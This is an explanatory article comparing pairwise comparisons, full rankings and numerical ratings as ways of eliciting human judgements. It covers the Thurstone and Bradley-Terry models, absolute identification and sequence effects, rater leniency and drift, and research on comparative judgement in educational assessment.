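# Pairwise comparisons, full rankings and numerical ratings: how reliably people answer each, and how to design questions for group decisions

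## Three ways to ask, and what counts as a reliable answer

Pairwise comparisons, full rankings and numerical ratings are three ways of asking people to judge a set of options. Examiners use them to grade essays, psychologists to measure attitudes, firms to test products and committees to choose between proposals. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and picks the better one, or the one with more of some quality, such as weight or difficulty. In a full ranking, the person orders all the options from best to worst. In a rating, the person gives a single option a number or grade on a fixed scale. Psychologists also call this a score or an absolute judgement.

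Suppose a neighbourhood has money for one of six projects: a playground, street trees, a bicycle lane, bus shelters, library repairs or a community garden. The council can ask each resident to rate all six, say from 0 to 10. It can ask residents to compare two projects at a time, choosing from 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 / 2). Or it can ask each resident for a full ranking, which means picking one of 720 possible orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

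Comparisons and rankings are ordinal because they give only the order of the options. Ratings are cardinal, at least in principle, because they also show how far apart the options are. A resident who gives the playground 9, the trees 8 and the bus shelters 2 puts the trees close to the playground and the shelters far below both. Those scores can be turned into a ranking, and a ranking into answers to all 15 pairs, but the scores can't be recovered from either.

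Always asking for ratings and discarding the detail the council does not need makes sense only if an order computed from scores contains no more error than the choices people make directly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a statistical study of when to ask for ratings and when to ask for comparisons. If people's ratings are less reliable than their choices, much of the extra detail in a rating may be noise.

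### Accuracy, reliability and validity

"Error" can mean several things here. Accuracy is agreement with a known correct answer. If the council asks which of two projects will cost more, it can eventually check the answers against the invoices, but if it asks which project a resident would rather have, there is no known correct answer to check against.

Shah and colleagues met this problem in their experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Five of their seven tasks had correct answers, including estimating the distance between cities and counting spelling mistakes. The other two, judging advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, did not. For those two, they counted the share of answers on which participants disagreed with each other as "error". Disagreement is reasonable to count, but it differs from error because a parent who picks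 the playground and a cyclist who picks the bicycle lane can disagree without either being mistaken.

Reliability is the agreement of answers with each other, whether they come from one person at different times or from different people. A council can check the first kind by asking the same resident about a playground and trees in March and again in April. If the resident's answer changes without any new information, the answer is noisy. Steady disagreement between two residents is different, because the council asked in order to learn about such differences.

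Much of the research on formats measures agreement between people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same images of paintings both in pairs and by score. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical orders), was higher for pairs in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality. Since paintings have no answer key, the result doesn't show whether the experts were right.

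Education researchers often measure reliability with a split-half test, which Jones and Davies (2023) describe in *Comparative judgement in education research*. The researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, computes a scale of the options from each group's comparisons, and correlates the two scales. The researcher repeats this, typically 100 times, and takes the median correlation. In one of the paper's examples, two groups independently compared the same 18 test responses, and the correlation was 0.896. That figure is the reliability of a scale built from many answers, and it is easy to mistake for the reliability of a single answer. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that judges in such exercises look at each script many times, while in ordinary marking only one or two people see it. Some of the high reliability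 may therefore come from how many times each script is judged.

Validity is whether the answers measure what the council wants to measure, and reliable answers can lack it. Imagine a questionnaire that prints a picture beside each project and asks which of two would do more for the neighbourhood. The playground gets an architect's bright watercolour and the library repairs a dim photograph of a leaking roof. If residents simply choose the prettier picture, they will give the same answers next month and agree with their neighbours. Reliability of both kinds will be excellent, and the council will have measured its pictures. (The converse does not hold. Answers that change at random cannot be a valid measure of anything.)

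A milder effect appears in real assessments. *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) describes studies in which judges compared pupils' written answers to open-ended mathematics tasks. Among secondary pupils, numeracy test results predicted the scores from these comparisons, but written communication test results did not. Among primary pupils, both did, so the comparisons partly reflected how well a child could write.

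Researchers briefly disputed whether agreement among judges is enough to show that a measure is valid. Alastair Pollitt, who brought comparative judgement into English examinations, had asked whether there could be better evidence of validity than agreement among many judges. Kelly and colleagues attacked that idea and listed Jones and Inglis among its supporters. Jones and Inglis replied that they had never held it, and agreed that researchers must test the validity of any new measure against evidence.

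### Latent value and the models of an answer

To reason about error when nobody can look up the correct answer, statisticians give each option a latent value, an unobserved worth or magnitude that every answer reflects with some error. Here wᵢ is the latent value of project i, which need not correspond to euros or visitor numbers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose model appears below, later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit of such a scale is "frankly subjective".

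The usual model of a rating is then very simple:

score = wᵢ + e

Here e is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the playground's latent value is 7 and s is 1, about two-thirds of its scores will fall between 6 and 8.

For a comparison, the model gives the probability that a person picks option i over option j:

P(i over j) = F((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise in comparisons, and F is a function that turns the gap between two latent values into a probability. F rises from 0 to 1, equals one half where the gap is zero, and satisfies F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so the order of the two options doesn't matter. Because the formula uses only the gap between latent values, adding ten to the latent value of all six projects leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore can't tell from any number of comparisons whether residents like all six projects or none.

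In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a model of this form for measuring qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the observation that a person who sees the same pair again will sometimes choose differently, and used the proportion of times one item is chosen over another to work out how far apart the two are.

In the Thurstone model, a person's impression of an option follows a normal distribution around the option's latent value, and the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. F is then the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. In the simplest version, Thurstone's "Case V", impressions of every option vary independently and by the same amount. If each impression has standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation σ = s√2, or about 1.41s.

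The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ))

Suppose that the playground lies 1 unit above the bus shelters and σ is 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), where e is the constant 2.718…, so a resident picks the playground with probability 0.73. The Thurstone model gives Φ(1), or 0.84. Most of the difference comes from the units. The logistic curve is flatter, and a gap of about 1.7 on its scale corresponds to a gap of 1 on the normal scale. After that adjustment, the two models make nearly the same predictions.

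Error rates depend heavily on the size of the gap between the options. Jones and Davies give an example with three pieces of student work whose Bradley–Terry scores are 1.65, 1.54 and −0.72. A judge picks the best over the worst with probability 0.91, but the best over the runner-up with probability only 0.53, even though the judge and the noise are the same in both cases. An error rate therefore reflects the options as much as the people or the format, so a fair test of two formats has to use the same options for both.

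The method also requires some inconsistency in people's answers. If every resident chose the playground over the bus shelters every time, the proportion would be 1 and the model's estimate of the gap would be infinite.

Thurstone first wrote the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, then extended it to many people who judge each pair once. The extension assumes that impressions follow a normal distribution across the group. Thurstone thought this safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. A neighbourhood of parents and cyclists may well be split like this. If so, σ combines each resident's wavering with settled disagreements between residents, and the group's latent value for the bicycle lane is a kind of average that perhaps no resident holds.

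### One claim, three questions

Writers often take it as known that people compare more reliably than they rate. According to *Comparative Separation* (2026), a paper on test data that consist of comparisons, Thurstone's law "established" this. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) presents it more carefully, as an assumption of the method. Jones and Davies introduce it as an assumption but later say that the law states it.

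The law is an equation for turning proportions into distances, and it contains no such finding. Kelly and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the claim in research on educational assessment. They found that researchers rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, and rarely examine what either showed. Laming held that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another, but he added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal" and spent much of a book on how badly people make them.

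Suppose a resident scores two projects and the council then checks which score is higher. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the better project gets the higher score with probability Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ)/(s√2)). Case V of Thurstone's model gives the same probability for a direct choice. So if a score simply reported the resident's impression, asking for a choice instead would be no more reliable. Any advantage of choices has to come from something this simple model leaves out. People may add error when they turn an impression into a number, or two options seen together may share errors that cancel.

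Experiments are therefore needed to show whether comparisons contain less error per answer. Jones and Davies give the example of weights, where people's estimates of a single object's weight vary but people agree on which of two objects is heavier. To test this properly, researchers need answers about the same options in both formats, and either an answer key or repeated answers from the same people.

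Answering questions takes residents' time, so a council should ask whether comparisons contain less error than ratings per minute of effort. A single comparison can be quicker than a rating, but it takes many comparisons to place each option. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of science reports in which one comparison took 33 seconds and marking one report took 51. Jones and Davies repeat a common guideline of ten comparisons for every item. At that rate the comparisons would take 330 seconds per report, long enough to mark each report six times, so the fair test is whether ten comparisons are more reliable than six marks. A single comparison is also not always quicker than a rating. It was in all seven of Shah and colleagues' tasks, but Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give. The ratings in their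 model are only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A format with less error per answer need not help the neighbourhood choose a better project. In the spelling task of Shah and colleagues, how the two formats compared depended on the measure. Participants who compared paragraphs got 40% of the answers wrong. Those who counted the mistakes in each paragraph got 42% wrong, once the researchers had turned the counts into comparisons. But when the researchers combined the answers of five people at a time to estimate the latent values, the counts gave a slightly lower average squared error (0.350 against 0.358), though the difference was well within the margin of error. The estimates from comparisons reproduced the correct order of the paragraphs much better than those from counts.

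The outcome for the council will depend on the rule that turns answers into a choice. The rule might pick the project that beats every other by majority, or add up each project's places in the residents' rankings. The outcome will also depend on how the council measures a bad result. One measure is the probability of selecting the best option, which treats every other choice as an equal failure. Goldberger and Rudi prefer the expected shortfall in value between the options selected and the best ones. Suppose the playground is worth 7.1, the community garden 7.0 and the bus shelters 3. The neighbourhood then loses 0.1 in value if the council chooses the garden and 4.1 if it chooses the shelters. A format that often confuses the playground with the garden, but rarely selects the shelters, would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

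## Why numerical scores are inconsistent

Psychologists use a task called absolute identification to measure the error people add when they turn an impression into a number. The experimenter chooses items that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. A listener hears one tone at a time, in random order, and gives its number. In most versions, a screen then shows the correct number, and the next tone plays about a second later. The listener is in effect rating the tones on a scale from 1 to 10, except that every tone has a correct rating.

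### How few levels people can name

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) collected the early results. In an experiment by Pollack, listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. They often confused five or more, even though the tones ranged from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second, roughly from a deep hum to a piercing whistle.

Miller expressed the limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another, so a person who names eight tones perfectly conveys three bits. As Pollack went from 2 tones to 14, the information in the tones rose from 1 bit to 3.8, but the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5. A listener could convey as much by sorting the tones into about six classes without error. Loudness gave 2.3 bits, or about five levels, and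 the saltiness of water 1.9, or about four. The average over all the qualities Miller could find was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels. (A few people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones. Miller admitted having no explanation for them.)

Poor hearing does not explain the limit. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the amount of information in the answers hardly changed. A listener who can name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't name all ten in a single series. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people named two neighbouring items almost perfectly when those were the only items, but much less well when they were part of a larger set.

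A finer scale doesn't help either. Hake and Garner asked people where a pointer stood between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions that occurred, but both groups' answers conveyed about 3.25 bits of information. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected finer ones add little, and he thought they were fairly right, at least for pitch.

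Stewart and colleagues ran the task with 120 students, who each heard 840 tones from a set of six, eight or ten. The answers conveyed between 1.26 and 1.52 bits, enough to distinguish fewer than three levels, and larger sets did not increase this. Yet the students nearly always knew whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before. Only 1.2% of their answers went up from the last correct number when the pitch had gone down, or the reverse. This error rate was probably higher for neighbouring tones, since most successive tones were more than one step apart, but the students were still much better at judging direction than at naming the tones.

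### How earlier items pull on an answer

Part of the error depends on the items that came before. A listener tends to answer too low when tone 7 comes just after tone 2, and too high when it comes just after tone 10. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the answer moves towards the previous item. Items from two or more turns back usually have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects.

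These effects change when nobody tells the listener the correct number, as is normal in a survey. The previous answer then has more influence, and answers also shift towards items from further back. In Laming's *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (2023), four people each judged 3,000 tones at ten loudness levels without feedback. When the same loudness came twice in a row, the two answers correlated at between 0.52 and 0.74, depending on the person. Laming calculated these correlations separately for each loudness and then averaged them, so differences between the tones could not have produced them. If each answer had its own independent error, as in the simple model of a rating, the correlation would have been about zero. Instead, a person who scored a tone too high the first time tended to do so again. The correlation was much weaker after a large change in loudness.

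### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues proposed that people do this task without any lasting memory of how each tone sounds. In their relative judgment model, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one and adds that distance to the number the screen has just displayed:

answer = last correct number + (perceived difference / λ) + noise

Here λ (lambda) is the difference that the listener counts as one step on the scale. In the model, the difference between two tones is the logarithm of their ratio, so tones that rise by a constant percentage are equally spaced.

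The listener partly confuses each difference with the differences heard just before, so the perceived difference is not quite the true one. Suppose the last three tones in a set of ten were 9, 4 and 7, and the listener must now name the 7, having just seen 4 on the screen. The true difference is +3, so a listener who perceived it perfectly would answer 4 + 3 = 7. But the previous difference, from 9 down to 4, was −5. If a tenth of that is added to the new difference (close to the 11% that best fitted the students' answers), the perceived difference is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With λ at 1, and ignoring earlier tones, the listener arrives at 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and may well answer 6.

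The same leak produces both sequence effects. Writing the estimate out in terms of the three tones gives

estimate = current tone + 0.1 × previous tone − 0.1 × tone before that

The previous tone has a plus sign, so a low one, like the 4, lowers the answer. The earlier tone has a minus sign, so a high one, like the 9, also lowers it. Together they make the 7 seem lower than it is.

The noise term explains the limit on levels. Once the listener knows that the tone is higher than 4, six answers remain, from 5 to 10. The model assumes that noise grows in proportion to the number of remaining answers. With the values that best fitted the experiment, the standard deviation of the noise on this trial is about 1.3 steps, which is enough to turn a 7 into a 6 or an 8. Adding tones to the set increases the number of possible answers and therefore the noise, so extra tones add mistakes faster than they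 add information.

To test the model, Stewart and colleagues gave people false feedback. Nineteen students identified ten tones by number, and on 5% of trials the screen showed a number one away from the correct answer. If people add a difference to the last number, their next answer should be off by one in the same direction, but it moved by 0.57 on average. The researchers suggest that it moved by less than one because people also make some use of the tone before last. The next answer also moved when a student had made a mistake and the screen falsely confirmed it. This is evidence against the explanation that students shift their whole scale to correct an apparent mistake, since in these cases they saw no mistake to correct.

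### The dispute over the model

The noise assumption soon proved inconsistent with the data. If tone 10 follows tone 1, nine answers remain possible, and if it follows tone 5, only five do, so the model implies more noise after the larger jump. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (Brown, Marley and Lacouture, 2007) showed that people do not become less accurate in this way. (This is Scott Brown; Gordon Brown helped to devise the model.) Some settings brought the model closer to the data, but they led to wrong predictions elsewhere.

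In *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart found the disputed pattern in three more data sets and accepted that any model should explain it. When the original model was fitted to each person's answers trial by trial instead of to averages, it did predict higher accuracy after the largest jumps, but the predicted improvement was smaller than the real one. A revised version, in which people sometimes compare a tone with the one two trials earlier, came closer. Stewart also conceded that if the model allowed comparison with any earlier tone, it would become one of its rivals, in which people match each tone against memories of the whole set.

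Researchers also disagreed about tones separated by unequal steps in loudness. When experimenters played tones of 58, 60 and 62 decibels, and then lowered the softest to 54, people confused the other two more often, though neither had changed. Brown and other colleagues argued that a listener who copes with uneven steps must know something absolute about the tones. *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (Stewart and Matthews, 2009) replied that a listener can learn the spacing from differences alone, by hearing that tone 2 is much louder than tone 1 and tone 3 is only slightly louder than tone 2. By then, the disagreement was partly about what to call the same knowledge.

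Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked sixteen students to make the supposed comparison explicitly. The students saw one line at a time, from a set of eight lengths, and reported how many sizes it differed from the previous line. For large differences they did no better than chance, and when the same line appeared twice in a row they recognised this only 35% of the time. In a separate experiment, students named lines by number and also searched for the match to a target line among all eight on the screen. In both tasks they made the most errors in the middle of the range, which fits the idea that people compare each line with memories of the set, but the pattern of errors also differed significantly between the tasks.

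This result counts against the relative judgment model but doesn't refute it. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that people might use differences without being able to report them. Their screen also showed the size of the last jump, whereas the usual task shows the number of the last item, so the students lacked the number to which, under the model, people add the difference. The 35% is also hard to reconcile with the tone experiment, in which students who heard the same tone twice in a row named it correctly more than 98% of the time. Either the reporting task was unusually confusing, or people recognise repeats without measuring a difference.

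Even the most successful rival theory includes some relative judgement. It assumes that people remember the two ends of the range, but to explain how well they name a repeated item, it has the previous item replace one of those ends on 62.5% of trials, which Guest and colleagues think is far too often. Laming rejects both kinds of theory, arguing that people register only whether an item is greater than, less than or about the same as the last, and that their sense of how much greater becomes vaguer as the gap grows.

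For anyone who collects scores, the dispute matters less than the results that every model has to reproduce. People can convey only a few levels reliably, and the number they give an item depends on the items that came before it and the others in the set. Under any of the models, these results can explain why the same project might get a 7 on one questionnaire and a 6 on another.

### From tones to opinions

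Tone experiments alone don't show how people judge policies or essays, because the tones differ in only one respect and people identify items better when they differ in several. Miller reports 4.6 bits for the position of a dot in a square, against 3.25 for a pointer on a line, and people can recognise hundreds of faces. A resident who scores a playground can also remember reasons for liking it, which a listener can't do with a tone. But the resident still has to combine cost, noise and children's pleasure into one number, and recognising the playground doesn't help with that.

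Ratings of faces are closer to opinions. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, showed women 80 photographs of men, twice each and in random order, and asked them to rate the men's attractiveness from 1 to 8. Among the 25 women in the analysis, each extra point they gave the previous face raised their next rating by about 0.21. Each extra point in the previous face's average rating, collected earlier from a separate group, lowered their next rating by about 0.23. So the women tended to stay close to the last number they had used, but they also tended to rate a face lower when the one before it was more attractive. Huang and colleagues describe a similar result for estimates of chair prices, which moved towards the previous estimate and away from the previous chair's true price.

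The pattern does not hold in every setting. *Showup* experiments ask a witness whether a single person is the culprit. In *Showup identification decisions for multiple perpetrator crimes*, witnesses who had picked someone were more likely to pick the next person in one experiment and less likely in another, and in each experiment the effect appeared only between certain decisions. Sequence effects are plausible when people score policies, but their size and direction would need testing in that setting.

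### Leniency, spread, drift and bunching

Opinion scales add another difficulty, because nobody tells residents what a 7 means. A more realistic model of one resident's score is

score = a + b × value + drift + error

Value is how much the project is worth to that resident, which can't be observed directly. Leniency, a, is the amount by which the resident scores everything high or low. Spread, b, is the number of points the resident adds for each extra unit of value. Drift is any change in the resident's standards during the session, including the influence of the previous project, and error is whatever remains.

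Suppose Anna and Ben value all six projects identically. Anna is generous and uses a narrow part of the scale, with a = 4 and b = 0.5. Ben is harsh and uses a wider part, with a = −1 and b = 1. Ben also grows stricter as he goes, taking off another half point with each project after the first. The table lists the projects in questionnaire order and leaves out random error.

| Project | Value to both | Anna's score | Ben's score without drift | Ben's score with drift |
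|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library repairs | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bus shelters | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Street trees | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Bicycle lane | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Playground | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Community garden | 7 | 7.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

Leniency does harm mainly when residents score different projects, because if everyone scores everything, it adds the same amount to each project's total. Anna gives the bus shelters a 5, and Ben gives the street trees a 5 before any drift, although both like the trees far more. Huang and colleagues excluded three of their 28 participants because their average ratings were unusually far from everyone else's, one above and two below. A council could not safely do that with residents, because it can't tell from the scores alone whether Anna is a lenient marker or really thinks that all six projects are good.

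Differences in spread cause trouble even when everyone scores everything. Anna scores the playground 3 points above the bus shelters, and Ben scores it 6 points above. If Anna's tastes were reversed, with the shelters worth 8 to her and the playground 2, she would score the shelters 3 points higher. Ben would still score the playground 6 points higher, so it would win on the total, though the two residents care equally and want opposite things. Spread does vary between people. When they had no feedback, each of Laming's four observers raised their average answer by between 0.62 and 0.92 for each step up in loudness. Among the women who rated faces, the corresponding figures ran from 0.55 to 2.21, but some of that variation must reflect taste, because a woman who disagreed with the separate group about who was handsome would get a low figure however much of the scale she used.

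Drift can reverse the order of two projects. Ben prefers the garden to the library repairs by two units, but he rated the library first and the garden last, so the library gets 4 and the garden 3.5. If every resident saw the projects in this order and became stricter, the garden's scores would all be too low, and adding more residents would not correct this. A council can limit the damage by giving each resident a different random order, which turns a bias against the last project into noise spread over all six. Ben's scores drift steadily downward, but in Laming's model the reference point moves from one item to the next in no fixed direction, and a person's general expectation of what the items are like keeps it from moving too far.

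The equation also doesn't account for the ends of the scale. If Anna were more generous still, with a = 7, the formula would give the trees 10, the garden 10.5 and the playground 11, but she would have to write 10 for all three. Laming explains answers to the loudest and softest tones in the same way, supposing that a listener whose first impression is 11 or 12 has to say 10. People in the tone experiments otherwise tended to keep to the middle of the scale, so ratings don't always bunch at the top. Bunching becomes likely where most options are good or where people are reluctant to give low scores. The council then can't tell how people would order the projects competing to win.

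## Which errors a side-by-side comparison removes

Ben preferred the community garden to the library repairs, but he scored the garden lower because he had grown stricter by the time he reached it. If the council had shown him both projects at once, his strictness would have affected both equally and cancelled out, so he would have picked the garden. The full form of Thurstone's law accounts for this cancellation with a correlation term that the simple Case V leaves out.

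### The full law

In modern notation, the law Thurstone published in 1927 is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

Here μA and μB are the latent values of the two options, and σA and σB are the standard deviations of a person's impressions of them from one occasion to the next. Thurstone expected this variation to be large for ambiguous items. Suppose the playground is worth one unit more than the garden and the errors in the two impressions are unrelated. If σA and σB are both 1, the resident picks the playground 76% of the time. If the garden plan is a vague sketch and its standard deviation is 3, that falls to 62%, though the gap in value is the same.

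The last term, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the two errors within a single judgement. Thurstone's example was a person who looks at two samples of handwriting in a slightly more generous mood than usual. Both samples then look better than they normally would, so ρ is positive. Each impression has three parts:

impression of A = μA + mood + error A

impression of B = μB + mood + error B

When a person compares the samples, they in effect subtract one impression from the other, which cancels the effect of their mood, however strong it was. The term −2ρσAσB in the formula represents this removal of shared error from the difference.

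Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse. This contrast makes ρ negative and adds error to the difference. He thought it was strong for weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things like handwriting. He set ρ to zero in all his simplified versions of the law, so those versions include no cancellation of errors.

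Comparisons alone aren't always enough to estimate how much error has cancelled. If each pair had its own correlation ρ, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. If ρ is the same for every pair and all the impressions vary equally, changing ρ only changes the unit of the scale.

### How much it helps to cancel drift

Suppose the true gap between two projects is 1. A resident's impression of each project has its own error, with a standard deviation of 1, and each scoring occasion adds drift, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the resident scores the projects on different occasions, the difference between the scores contains four independent errors, two from the impressions and two from drift. Their variances add up to 4, so the standard deviation is 2, and the scores put the projects in the right order with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%.

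If the resident judges the projects side by side, the drift is the same for both and cancels out. Two errors remain, and their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the resident picks the better project with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. In the law's terms, σA and σB are √2 in both cases, but judging the projects side by side raises ρ from 0 to 0.5.

| True gap | Right order from separate scores | Right choice side by side |
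|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

"Right" here means in agreement with the latent values. The law does not require this standard because it uses the proportion of similar judgements rather than correct ones, as Thurstone notes in *Three Psychophysical Laws*.

A side-by-side comparison gives a council little help in separating two almost equally good projects, because the resident's separate errors about each project are much larger than the gap between them, and both methods are close to guessing. The reduction in errors peaks at about 8 percentage points when the gap is around 1.7. With a gap of 3, mistakes are rare, but the comparison prevents most of them, cutting the error rate from 7% to 2%.

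The council could also reach 76% by having the resident score both projects in two separate rounds and averaging the scores, if all the errors are independent between rounds. One comparison then orders the two projects as reliably as four scores, though each score also helps to place its project against the other four projects.

These figures depend on the amount of drift. If its standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, separate scores would be right 74% of the time, and side-by-side comparison would lose most of its advantage. If, in the original example, contrast between the projects outweighed the shared drift so that ρ was −0.25, the side-by-side choice would be right only 67% of the time, slightly less often than separate scores.

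### Errors that scores can shed too

Leniency is the error that advocates of comparisons mention most often, but a person's own scores can remove it just as well. In the earlier model of a score, the difference between one resident's scores for projects A and B is

spread × (value of A − value of B) + (drift at A − drift at B) + (error at A − error at B)

Leniency cancels out of the difference between two projects, and spread makes that difference larger or smaller but can't reverse it. So Anna's generosity and narrow use of the scale don't affect the order in which she puts the projects.

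Comparisons can still reduce errors from drift, from differences in how people use the scale when the council combines or compares their scores, and any error people add in turning an impression into a number. The council could reduce the first two without giving up scores. To reduce drift, it could print all six projects on one page and let residents adjust their scores before handing them in, so that they apply the same standards to every project. To reduce differences between residents, it could rescale each person's scores to the same average and spread, though this would also erase any real difference in how strongly residents feel. The third error is harder to avoid. If writing down a number adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, two scores will be in the right order only 69% of the time, even with no drift between them.

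Benton and Gallacher tested how much of the advantage of side-by-side comparison remains once differences in leniency are removed, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). They used 150 essays from an English examination for 16-year-olds. In one study, 16 examiners had compared random pairs of essays, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. In another, 17 different examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40. They recreated every comparison from the marks. If a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, Benton and Gallacher took one marker's marks for both and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal.

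This procedure removes each marker's leniency but keeps the drift and any error in choosing a number. If those errors were large, the rebuilt comparisons should have been worse than the real ones. Benton and Gallacher checked each set of essay scores by correlating it with the same pupils' results in other English assessments.

| Source of the essay scores | Correlation with English language task done in school | Correlation with English literature qualification |
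|---|---|---|
| One mark, unadjusted | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's average and spread | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, since the difference between 0.61 and 0.65 means little with about 120 pupils. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other", and that comparisons work well because each essay gets many judgements and a statistical model combines them.

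That conclusion is persuasive for leniency but less so for the other errors, because marking took longer than comparing. A comparison took 3.5 minutes, while Benton and Gallacher estimate that marking one essay took about 7. Each comparison rebuilt from marks therefore drew on about 14 minutes of marking, and the extra care may have made up for errors that a quick comparison avoids. However, unlike the markers, the examiners who made the real comparisons had experience of that examination paper, which should have favoured the comparisons.

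Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies without the statistical model. Reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases, so the model can't be the main reason for good results in the remaining studies. This is compatible with Benton and Gallacher's finding, since a comparison removes leniency before anyone applies a model, whereas marks have to be adjusted for it afterwards.

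### Whether feelings come with numbers

People may add more error when they put a number on a feeling than on a reasoned assessment. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015), who report six studies in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment*, proposed that feelings mainly indicate which of several things we like more, and that reasoning is better for judging how much each is worth. They suggest that feelings evolved to guide choices such as whether to fight or flee, which require only ranking the options, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this.

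In the first study, 539 people said which of two qualities they would rather rank and which they would rather rate. For faces, 60% wanted to rank attractiveness and rate intelligence, and 28% wanted the reverse. The split was closer, roughly 55% to 40%, for food (tastiness against ease of preparation) and gadgets (coolness against usefulness). In the second study, people tried both methods on the same faces. Of those who judged attractiveness, 60% thought ranking was the better fit, compared with 36% of those who judged intelligence.

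The third study used smell to evoke feelings. Students ranked or rated pictures of pastries, and some did so in a room that smelled of fresh pastry. The scent raised confidence in rankings from 5.0 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale but had no clear effect on confidence in ratings. Without the scent, students who ranked were no more confident than students who rated.

In the fourth study, students rated photographs of 12 people on one screen, either as possible dates or as teammates for a class project. Those who rated dates were less likely to work through the screen in order. Afterwards, they also remembered better how their own scores had ordered three of their favourites, placing an average of 2.0 correctly, compared with 1.6 for the other group. Nobody had asked the students to rank anyone, so people can evidently make comparisons while filling in a rating scale, and the two formats may differ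 less in practice than in theory.

The last two studies suggest that ranking may make people less attentive to amounts. In the fifth, people ranked or rated some pictures and then said what they would pay for a friend's DVDs. After ranking, they offered an average of $27 for five DVDs and $41 for ten. After rating, they offered $24 and $45, and people who had done neither offered $25 and $48. In the sixth, people imagined winning $25 in a lottery. Whether the other possible prize had been $15 or $50 affected their excitement more after ranking than after rating. Ranking could therefore be a poor choice for projects that differ mainly in how many residents they would serve. But Pham and colleagues note that the effects in these two studies were small and that all six studies used hypothetical scenarios.

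The studies are good evidence that people find ranking more natural when they go by feeling, and a council could reasonably take that into account when it asks which project residents like. But none of the studies measured whether rankings or ratings were more accurate, or whether people would give the same answers a month later, so they don't show that ratings contain more error.

### The dispute over the psychological rationale

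The cancellation argument assumes that a person judges both options under the same conditions. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs question whether this holds for school examinations. Thurstone used short statements and handwriting samples, which people can take in almost at once. An examination script may run to several pages, so a judge has to read one and remember it while reading the other. Kelly and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that judges may then rely on an internal standard, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

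*How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?* (2022) describes a study in which researchers watched examiners compare scripts and asked them to think aloud. Some examiners marked each script in the traditional way, although they had been told not to, because they could find no other way to compare them. A comparison based on two private marks can contain the same drift as two written marks.

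Kelly and colleagues also accuse advocates of inconsistency. Pollitt, for instance, argued that Thurstone's psychological assumptions were unnecessary because the method works even where they fail. Kelly and colleagues reply that nobody can justify a method by its psychology and also treat the details of that psychology as irrelevant. They add that most researchers use Case V, which Thurstone recommended only for "rather coarse scaling", and that Laming, unlike the advocates, concluded from his own research that examinations should keep to questions with objectively markable answers.

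These objections reveal a gap in the advocates' argument, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. Kelly and colleagues say so themselves, and expect that the missing evidence exists in other fields. The tone experiments are evidence of this kind, but they don't settle whether the conclusion holds for essays.

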